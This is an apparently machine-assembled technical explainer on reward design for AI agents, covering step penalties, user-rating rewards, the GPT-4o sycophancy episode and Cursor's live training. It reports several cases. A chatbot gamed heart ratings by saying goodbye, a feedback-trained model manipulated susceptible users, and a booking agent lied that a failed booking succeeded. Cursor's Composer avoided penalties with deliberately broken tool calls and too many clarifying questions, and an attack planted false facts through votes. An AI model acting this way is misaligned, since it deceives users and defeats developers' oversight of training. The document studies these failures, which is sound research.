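The improvements were consistent but modest. Across seven sets of questions, a seven-billion-parameter search agent trained with GRPO improved from 46.9% to 48.6%, and one trained with PPO improved from 37.9% to 40.0%. People who checked 100 of the labelled rollouts found both kinds of mark to be 89% accurate.

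How the scores enter the update matters as much as their accuracy. When Ma and colleagues compared every call's score with the average over all calls in the group, the agent learned to make fewer calls. Later calls tend to score lower because they build on earlier mistakes, so each extra call risked a below-average score. Comparing each call only with calls in the same position removed that incentive. With this correction, the agent averaged 2.72 calls instead of 2.36, and its accuracy was 1.3 points higher. The necessity mark was also needed, because an agent rewarded for quality alone made too many calls and had the lowest accuracy.

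### Paying for fewer steps

Steps take time and computing power, so developers have a reason to reward short rollouts. The obvious method is to subtract a small amount λ from the reward for each step. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and an agent solves a task in 30% of its attempts, each of which takes 20 steps. Its expected reward is 0.3 − 20λ if it tries and −λ if it quits after one step. Quitting therefore earns more when λ exceeds 0.3/19, or about 0.016.

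The threshold falls with the chance of success. For a task the agent solves 5% of the time, quitting pays once λ passes 0.0026. A penalty that gently discourages waste on easy tasks can therefore teach an agent to abandon hard ones, where it has the most to learn. A safer version charges for steps only when the attempt succeeds:

| Expected reward when the agent solves 30% of attempts | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.02 |
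|---|---|---|
| Every attempt pays for its steps: try for 20 steps | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Every attempt pays for its steps: quit after one | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Only successes pay for their steps: try for 20 steps | +0.24 | +0.18 |
| Only successes pay for their steps: quit after one | 0 | 0 |

*StateAlign* uses the safer kind of step penalty, because it multiplies the reward for success by 0.8 for each extra step and leaves the reward for failure at zero.

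Under GRPO, even a tiny step-penalty weight λ can reward giving up early. If eight attempts all fail, a pass-or-fail reward produces no update. But if seven of them took 20 steps and one quit after a single step, any step penalty gives the attempt that quit the highest reward in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives it an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone success among seven failures under a pass-or-fail reward.

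Liu and colleagues found that length penalties can sharply lower a model's score. They trained the same small model on 3,606 tasks and penalised turns and input tokens. Its score on SWE-bench Verified reached an unusually high early peak of 60.0% after 250 updates, then fell to 20.3% by update 350. When they also penalised output tokens, the score was 8.4% at update 500. Averaged over matching checkpoints, the runs with penalties scored 45.4% and 42.6%, compared with 51.9% without penalties.

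The explanation may be the incentive to quit. It can't be division by the standard deviation, which these runs didn't use. Under a penalty that grows with the share of the budget used, an agent that breaks off after two turns can score better than one that keeps trying and fails after a hundred. In later experiments, the team gave malformed or cut-off output a reward of −1 and left ordinary failures at 0, so that an agent could not score better by breaking off than by trying and failing.

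Training with a length penalty doesn't always collapse and can produce good results. An earlier Arctic-SWE configuration scaled its penalty within each group and reached 61.4% at update 500. FrogNano, a coding agent built on the same base model, penalized only successful attempts for length and reached 61.5%. Both also differed from the collapsed runs in other settings, so these results don't isolate the effect of the penalty's form.

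Rewarding longer reasoning doesn't reliably improve performance. When Qian and colleagues rewarded longer reasoning before a tool call, the reasoning got longer, but the smallest model's score fell from 46.2% to 33.2% and the Llama model's score rose by less than one percentage point.

### Length and behaviour rewards in a commercial agent

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of a commercial coding agent that developers use interactively, so speed is part of the product. Its length penalty is

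$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $x$ is a weighted sum of the agent's thinking, tool-call, tool-output and final-message tokens, its number of tool calls and its number of turns. The constants $k$ and $q$ set how sharply the curve bends. Each additional unit of effort costs less than the one before it. If $x$ simply counted tool calls, with $k=1$ and $q=0.5$ as illustrative values, the fourth call would cost 0.47 and the hundredth 0.10. A user waiting for a one-line change notices a few unnecessary calls more than someone who has handed over an afternoon's work.

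The bend in the penalty curve also weakens the incentive to quit long tasks. With a constant penalty per step, an agent needs a success rate about ten times as high to break even on a 200-step task as on a 20-step one. With the illustrative curve, the rate needs to be four times as high. Cursor says the penalty led to efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel. Like Dr. GRPO, Cursor's method also omits the division by the standard deviation, to keep small differences in behaviour from counting too much.

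Composer 2 also gets rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as writing a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. Its developers added some of these during training as they noticed new behaviors. For example, the model at one point left long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another stopped using any tool except the terminal. Neither behavior necessarily makes a test fail, so an outcome reward alone could leave both in place.

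### Neat work on the wrong problem

Valid calls show that an agent can use its tools correctly, and a low step count shows that it is efficient, but an agent can do well on both measures while editing the wrong file. A reward for commands that finish without an error would also discourage useful steps, such as running a failing test to reproduce a bug before fixing it, as programmers often do. Rerunning a test is wasteful if nothing has changed but necessary after an edit, so one version of Arctic-SWE's rule against repetition reset its count after each successful edit.

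For this reason, developers usually let the outcome dominate. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) counts the rewards for individual steps only if the long-term reward passes a threshold. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds a model's score for the agent's reasoning, between 0 and 1, at a weight of 0.3, so a wrong answer earns at most 0.3 and a correct one at least 1. With this addition, the agent's score rose from 34.0% to 36.9% on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks, and from 43.5% to 45.3% on a benchmark of web navigation.

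Giving the reasoning score a small weight keeps the outcome reward dominant only in groups where some attempts succeed. When all attempts fail, they differ only in their reasoning scores, so the update reinforces the failed attempt that the scoring model rated highest.

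## User ratings as the reward

An agent can make valid tool calls, pass every test and still do something its user didn't want. The user is well placed to notice, and most products offer a quick way to rate the result, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, stars or emoji. Most of the public evidence on training with these ratings comes from chatbots, whose users see everything the model wrote to them, while an agent's user may see only the final message.

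### From a click to a reward

Users rarely rate responses. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant at Google. The 372 programmers in their sample rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. On Meta's consumer chatbot, about one message in a thousand receives a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add by pressing and holding the message.

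Because ratings are rare, developers train a reward model to predict them and use its predictions as the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's version of this method, RLUF, in which the reward model predicts Love reactions.

Hearts were chosen partly because they correlated with user retention. When the share of hearts on a new user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For the same increase in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. These correlations may arise because users who already like the product are more inclined both to add hearts and to return.

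The training data consisted of a million chatbot messages, each with the label 1 if the user added a heart and 0 if not. At the natural rate, a million messages would include only about 1,000 hearts, so the team raised the share to 10%. A model with eight billion parameters read up to ten turns of conversation and the message, then produced a probability $p$ that the message would get a heart. Training minimised

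$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[s\log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big]$$

where $s$ is the label. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to what the user actually did. Han and colleagues named the resulting reward model P[Love].

Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, but a user normally rates a single answer. To see how much this matters, the team took a public set of comparisons, discarded one answer from each pair and trained a reward model on the remaining answers. Its accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 3%, and the drop shrank with more data. Single ratings can therefore train a reward model to compare several attempts at one task, which GRPO requires.

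The last step was to train the chatbot, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. It wrote four responses to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the update made that response more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. There were three reward models, each used on its own set of prompts. One was P[Love], and the other two, trained on expert annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for P[Love].

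### What the Love reward changed

Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three resulting chatbots and counted hearts over about a million prompts for each.

| Weight on P[Love] | Hearts per million messages (approx.) | Change | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

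The 28% rise is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37%. Even after the rise, users gave a heart to fewer than 0.2% of messages. The helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the share of unsafe responses in a safety test rose from 11.4% to 12.7%.

The growing number of goodbyes was reward hacking. Users often add a heart when a conversation ends happily, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. At the higher weight, the chatbot began ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed several lines of gibberish, it said goodbye after each one. Both chatbots trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one that wasn't.

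Otherwise, the main change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks but did not get longer, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone or style. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom add a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to compensate.

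A warmer tone may itself reduce accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that fine-tuning models for warmth raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11.0 points when the user stated a false belief. Those models were not trained on user ratings, so the result shows only that RLUF's cheerfulness could reduce accuracy.

P[Love] predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. These problems arose because a heart is a poor measure of whether an answer is good.

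### Who rates, and when

People are most likely to rate an answer when it delights them or, more often, when something breaks. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a product in which 34% of ratings were positive, although they put the true share of satisfactory interactions at 83%. The second number is itself an estimate, from an earlier publication on their own correction method, but the arithmetic is plausible. If a share $q$ of interactions satisfy the user, and dissatisfied users are $k$ times as likely to rate, the share of positive ratings is

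$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)k}$$

With $q$ at 0.83, a $k$ of about 9.5 is enough to bring the share down to 34%.

Developers can't work out $k$ from the ratings alone. In simulations by Morandi and Viswanathan, the raw average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction reduced the error to 4 to 13 points when they supplied a rough estimate of how often users press each button. Without that estimate, the error was 22 to 33 points.

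Training is less sensitive to this bias than measurement, because a reward only has to rank attempts correctly. If dissatisfied users are always 9.5 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, the better answer still gets the higher share of thumbs-up. The ranking goes wrong when the chance of a rating depends on the answer. Suppose a careful answer pleases 80% of users, and one in 1,000 of those pleased users adds a heart. A warm farewell pleases only 50%, but two in 1,000 of those pleased users add one. The farewell gets 1.0 hearts per thousand users and the careful answer 0.8, so a reward model that predicts hearts perfectly will score the farewell higher.

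*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another group at Meta, describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The group trained models to predict thumbs-up, thumbs-down, hearts, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation, and found four similar biases.

Delayed feedback was one problem. Users tended to rate the final answer but not the clarifying question that made it possible, so models trained on thumbs ratings learned to favour long answers over questions. A coding agent with the same bias might waste an hour of work because it didn't ask which of two configuration files to change.

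The ending bias resembled the bias toward goodbyes in RLUF. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common, so the reward model learned to associate those phrases with positive ratings.

The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varied between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict ratings fairly well from the use alone, without assessing the response. Every attempt in a GRPO group answers the same prompt, so the effect of this shortcut cancels out and does not help in choosing between attempts. The shortcut can also inflate a reward model's measured accuracy. P[Love] ranked a message with a heart above one without in 85% of cases, but that test compared messages from different conversations, so part of its success may have come from differences between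 kinds of conversation.

The fourth bias was confounding context, in which the reward models relied too heavily on the user's mood earlier in the conversation. A user who has been happy for ten turns will probably forgive a weak eleventh answer, and one who has been arguing may reject a good one.

### How far raters agree

Even careful raters often disagree about which response is better. Nie and colleagues had three trained annotators judge the same pairs of responses for how engaging they were. A reward model trained on these judgements agreed with one randomly chosen annotator on 60.2% of pairs. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, it matched them 71.0% of the time.

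If the model was guessing on the pairs that divided the annotators, the gap between these figures implies that the annotators were unanimous on roughly half the pairs. By that rough estimate, two trained annotators working from shared guidelines would agree about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. Ordinary users have no guidelines and want different things, so they presumably agree less.

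This disagreement among raters barely reduced the reward model's accuracy. A model trained on every label, including the contradictory ones, reached 70.6% accuracy on the unanimous pairs, compared with 70.9% for one trained only on unanimous labels. Biases that all raters share are more worrying, because adding more ratings doesn't average them out.

### Pleasant answers and good answers

The best-documented bias that users share is a liking for agreement. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In one of two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one willing to disagree. Those with the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing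 to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality.

Raters can also miss factual errors. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) reports user studies in which planted mistakes had no statistically significant effect on how correct people judged the answers to be.

More recent evidence suggests that people do prefer agreeable answers, but that the strength of the preference varies between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three large collections of human comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote between two models, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which used paid annotators in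 five countries, the gap was only 1.5 points. Much of the preference was also reasonable, since it appeared where the user was right.

The exception was moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid. For these claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the difference may come from the task, because voters pick a personal favourite and annotators may judge more deliberately. If so, ratings from a live product are likely to resemble the Chatbot Arena votes.

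Even a slight preference in the data can become a strong habit in the trained model. Suppose training raises the reward $r$ while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point $\pi_0$. The policy that best balances the two is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A reward model that learned nothing from Chatbot Arena except the overall preference for agreement would score the more agreeable answer higher by log(28.4/19.8), or 0.36. With $\beta$ at an illustrative 0.1, that small difference multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by about 37. Training usually stops well before this limit, and other qualities in the reward can pull the opposite way. But if those other rewards lose influence, little remains to hold the preference back.

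### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

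OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the combined model generally looked good before launch. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's, the users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable results despite the testers' impressions and launched the model.

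The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch the wrong decision, added tests for sycophancy, and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release.

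The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on thumbs-ups will flatter them and then do well in a test that counts thumbs-ups. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model differently.

OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the change came from the ratings, since the update altered several things at once and the company called its explanation an early assessment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most of the evidence in the wider research is observational, so it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or the combination of the two makes models more sycophantic.

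Sycophancy is usually present before a model is trained on ratings, so ratings are not its only source. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints, or versions saved during training, from 30 training paths that each led to a released open model. They gave each checkpoint a verdict on a moral question, had a simulated user push back, and measured how often the model gave way. On most paths, the model already yielded before post-training, the stage at which developers use human preferences. Post-training then raised or lowered the rate, typically by 11 percentage points, and largely determined which questions a model would yield on.

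### Why CharacterFlywheel used ratings only for ranking

Nie and colleagues also saw a warning sign in V12, the twelfth version of their character model. The previous version had increased engagement depth, a measure of how much active users use the product, by 18.2%. V12 reduced it by 2.9% and left the share of people using the product almost unchanged. It also used far more emoji.

The team's main offline measure was the win rate under a reward model trained on user conversations. V12 won 70.7% of comparisons with the previous version, while successful versions usually won between 50% and 65%. Under a second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, V12 won only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed V12 towards responses unlike any the first reward model had learned from, which made its scores unreliable. They now treat a win rate above 65% as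 a warning sign, and engagement improved again in later versions.

The team cited V12, along with the four biases, as a reason not to use user ratings directly in reinforcement learning, though V12 isn't a clean test of them because the main reward in this project came from annotators' comparisons. Instead, the team uses predicted ratings to help rank candidate responses. The software generates several responses to a real user's prompt, reward models score them, and the best one becomes an example for the next version to imitate if its score is high enough. The team kept only two of the predicted signals, thumbs-up and whether the user continues the conversation. It dropped the heart, which RLUF had relied on.

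Ranking alone probably doesn't prevent a policy from exploiting errors in predicted ratings. RLUF also picked the best of four responses, and its chatbot still learned to say goodbye. But RLUF repeated this selection over about 10,000 updates, each time choosing among responses from a model that earlier selections had changed. CharacterFlywheel builds its ranked examples once per version and gives the predicted ratings a secondary role, so its policy has far less opportunity to exploit their errors.

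### Learning which users to manipulate

An alarming experiment on user ratings predates the GPT-4o incident. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The training method, KTO, needs only single responses labelled good or bad, which thumbs ratings provide. In each round, the team collected conversations with the current model and trained it on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones.

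Researchers built four settings for training on user ratings. In one, users asked a chatbot to support them in doing something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. In another, users were unsure about a harmful choice, and those who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. In a third, on political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold.

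The fourth setting is the most relevant to agents. The user asked for a booking, the agent called its booking tool, and the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the agent admitted the failure. After training, the agent often claimed that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as if it had never called the tool. A reward based on the tool's result would have caught the lie, because the error was in the log.

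Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers then made the therapy-like setting more realistic by letting only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognise these susceptible users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. The targeting persisted when the researchers removed a hint in the descriptions that these users were gullible. An average over all users would hardly reveal the problem. With 2% susceptible users, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

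Attempts to reduce the harm worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it raised the model's benchmark scores and so made the model look safer. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected conversations as bad examples. These filters often helped, but none was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the agent from lying about its success, but the agent learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

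It is uncertain how far this applies to real products, because the researchers wrote the rules by which their simulated users gave ratings and chose settings where they expected trouble. Repeating the experiment on real people would raise ethical problems, so the best follow-up looks at ratings users had already given. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, or that the user was handing over moral judgements or personal decisions. Conversations with moderate or severe signs had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

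When users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values, ratings were well below average, often because the users said they regretted it. But when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average, presumably because the users didn't know the beliefs were false and so couldn't lower their ratings for that reason.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses had little effect on how common disempowering answers were. A reward with broader criteria can therefore avoid encouraging such answers as raw ratings do, though this one did little to discourage them.

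Users can also manipulate the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) showed that one ordinary user, using only prompts and votes, could change a feedback-trained model's behaviour for everyone. The attacker prompts the model until it happens to produce the desired output, then upvotes that output and downvotes the alternatives. The researchers planted invented facts and fake financial news in the model this way, and made it more likely to write insecure code.

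### The case for ratings

User ratings can reveal wants that no test covers, so developers have good reason to keep collecting them. If an agent fixes a bug but also rewrites a file that the user wanted left alone, every test may pass, and a thumbs-down may be the only sign that anything went wrong. Expert annotators can't fully replace user ratings, because they follow a developer's guidelines and may not share users' priorities.

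In its account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI still called user ratings "often useful", reasoning that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since it can mean that the answer was correct, that it was flattering, or that the conversation was over. Negative ratings may therefore be more useful for finding failures than positive ratings are as a reward to maximise. Negative ratings still need checking, because users also dislike justified refusals and honest reports of an error.

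CharacterFlywheel shows how developers can learn from users without relying on their ratings. The team found from live conversations that the model was answering many Hindi speakers in English. They collected examples of the failure, gathered extra comparisons to correct the reward model's preference for English, and cut the error rate on a hard test set from 75% to 1.5%. Most of the reward came from trained annotators, who compared responses to prompts from real conversations. Seven of the eight versions released this way increased engagement. Higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean that users benefited, but the approach combines the range of requests that only real users provide with the judgement of people who have time to read the answers.

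## Accepted edits and follow-up messages as the reward

The programmers in the Google study rated only 0.6% of their assistant's turns, but users respond to far more of an agent's work in other ways. They accept a suggestion or keep typing, leave an edit in place or undo it, and move on or complain. Developers can treat such behavioural user signals as judgements without interrupting anyone for a rating. Cursor, the company behind Composer 2, has described how it trains two of its products on these signals.

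### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model runs whenever someone types or moves the cursor, over 400 million times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on accepted and rejected suggestions.

Sometimes nobody could predict what the programmer will do next, and a wrong guess is distracting. One solution is a separate filter. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had one in 2022 that combined 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid anything that scored below 15%. Cursor built the decision into the reward instead. In its simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the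 expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.25, so a model that maximises the reward makes no suggestion unless it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. In general, a reward of $a$ for acceptance and a penalty of $b$ for rejection give a threshold of $b/(a+b)$. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

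A fixed threshold ignores how much time a suggestion could save. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) derives the threshold from the programmer's time:

$$P^*=\frac{t_{\text{check}}+t_{\text{wait}}}{t_{\text{write}}-t_{\text{edit}}}$$

Here $t_{\text{check}}$ is the time to check the suggestion, $t_{\text{wait}}$ is the delay before it appears, $t_{\text{write}}$ is the time to write the code after rejecting it, and $t_{\text{edit}}$ is the time to correct it after accepting it. Suppose there is no delay, checking takes 3 seconds, writing takes 20 and correcting takes 8. The threshold is then 3/12, or 25%. If the programmer could write the code in 14 seconds, the threshold would rise to 50%. A system that always used 25% would therefore show too many suggestions for code that is quick to write.

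Cursor's training method needs on-policy data, and every update makes the previous suggestions out of date. The company therefore releases each new version to users and collects their reactions to it, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle. If requests arrive at an even rate, each cycle covers 25 to 33 million of them.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but users were interrupted less. If they had previously accepted a quarter of suggestions, for example, the number they rejected would have fallen by 28%.

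The model learns little from this reward about when it should have made a suggestion but didn't. Making no suggestion earns 0 even if the programmer would have welcomed one, and in the formula Cursor gives, a reward of 0 leaves the weights unchanged. If the model wrongly stops making suggestions in some situation, it can recover only by occasionally making one there.

### What an acceptance measures

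Suggestions with a high acceptance rate aren't necessarily useful. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) cites earlier research in which optimising for acceptance produced shorter and typically less useful suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to get right but saves only one keystroke. Rejected suggestions can also help, for instance by reminding a programmer of a function's name even though the rest of the line is wrong.

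Programmers sometimes accept code before they have judged it. *Reading Between the Lines: Modeling User Behavior and Costs in AI-Assisted Programming* (2022), a study of Copilot users, found that programmers who were putting off thinking about a suggestion accepted it 98% of the time, compared with 12% for those who were thinking about what to write next. Some accepted a suggestion only to see it with syntax highlighting, or to see what Copilot would suggest next.

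Users later delete or rewrite many of the suggestions they accept. Users of Ansible Lightspeed, a code completion service, accepted 65.9% of its suggestions, according to *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024). The figure drops to 49.1% if suggestions that users then deleted or substantially rewrote don't count as accepted, so about a quarter of the acceptances were false positives by that stricter standard.

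Acceptance also depends on the person. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers who had accepted a larger share of past suggestions were more likely to accept new ones. Cursor reports that less experienced programmers accept Tab's suggestions more readily, while more experienced programmers more readily accept an agent's edits. A live user normally judges only one attempt at a task, so an easily pleased user raises the reward for whatever the model did.

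### Training Composer on live sessions

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar method for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Composer learns mainly in simulated coding environments, but users are much harder to simulate than computers, so the team also trains it on real sessions.

Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version and converts billions of tokens of interaction into rewards. After updating the weights, the company runs the new version on its benchmarks to check that it hasn't become worse, then releases it. The short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy.

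Cursor hasn't published the reward formula, but its A/B tests show which user behaviour it considers informative. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two measures. The first, "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's proposed code that remains in the user's project after fixed intervals. For the second, a language model reads the user's reply to judge whether they were satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature probably is, while one who pastes in a stack trace, the error report from a crashed program, probably isn't.

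In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the live training produced these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit remains in the project | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three figures come from Cursor, which gives no baseline rates, number of users or margins of error. The first two also measure the kind of behaviour the training rewards, so the figures show that Composer did better on the signals Cursor chose, but not that its code was better. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had the same weakness. Lower latency does benefit users, although an agent can also become faster by doing less.

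Live training can't replace simulation. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, called live training "pretty inefficient". Another guest, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks, noted that a simulation can run 16 or 128 attempts at one task, while a live user provides one. A bad attempt also wastes the user's time. If the agent is bad, people stop using it and giving feedback, so Cursor can use live training only to improve an agent that is already good.

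### Two exploits and a defence

Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first was to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so these attempts were never penalized.

Discarded examples can't directly reinforce a behaviour, so this one probably spread because training penalised other failures. As ordinary failed attempts became less likely, some of their probability would have shifted to actions that training never penalised, because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

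The second exploit Composer learned was to respond to risky requests with a clarifying question. Part of the reward came from its edits, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are sensible when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer asked them, and its editing rate began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Thumbs ratings had the opposite effect in CharacterFlywheel, where reward models trained on them learned to undervalue clarifying questions.

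Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data and converts it into rewards. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish and will object, while an agent that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

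That last point is true by definition, but reward hacking happens where the reward fails to capture what users want. The rest of the argument is persuasive for failures that users notice. An agent that writes the expected test answer into the program can earn full reward in a simulation, but a user who runs the program on other inputs will soon complain. Cassano also says that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks to raise their reward, an opportunity that real sessions remove.

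However, the two exploits don't show users doing this policing. Cursor credits its own monitoring with catching the second and doesn't explain how it found the first. Complaints about the broken calls couldn't have corrected the model while Cursor was discarding those examples. Users also can't object to a failure they can't see, such as the hidden error message in the booking experiment. Live training gives engineers real cases of cheating to investigate, but they still have to look for them.

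### Complaints as training data

A written reply can explain what went wrong, and users of coding agents write many such replies. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. Yet a language model gave 87.5% of the sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. Complaints are evidently common in sessions that go fairly well, so a reward that counted each one as a failure would penalise a lot of useful work.

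Such replies are also hard to identify automatically. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu and colleagues labelled every user turn after the first in 108 chatbot conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. More than half of these turns contained feedback, little of it positive. When they asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback, it found only 36% of the turns that contained any, and 39% of the turns it flagged contained none. Praise was also sometimes misleading, because some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

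The team then tested whether complaints could improve two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to requests that had led to complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint, and the small models learned to imitate those answers. GPT-4 scored the results on two benchmarks: MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. With data from WildChat, the scores were:

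| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers, complaint not used | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint used | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

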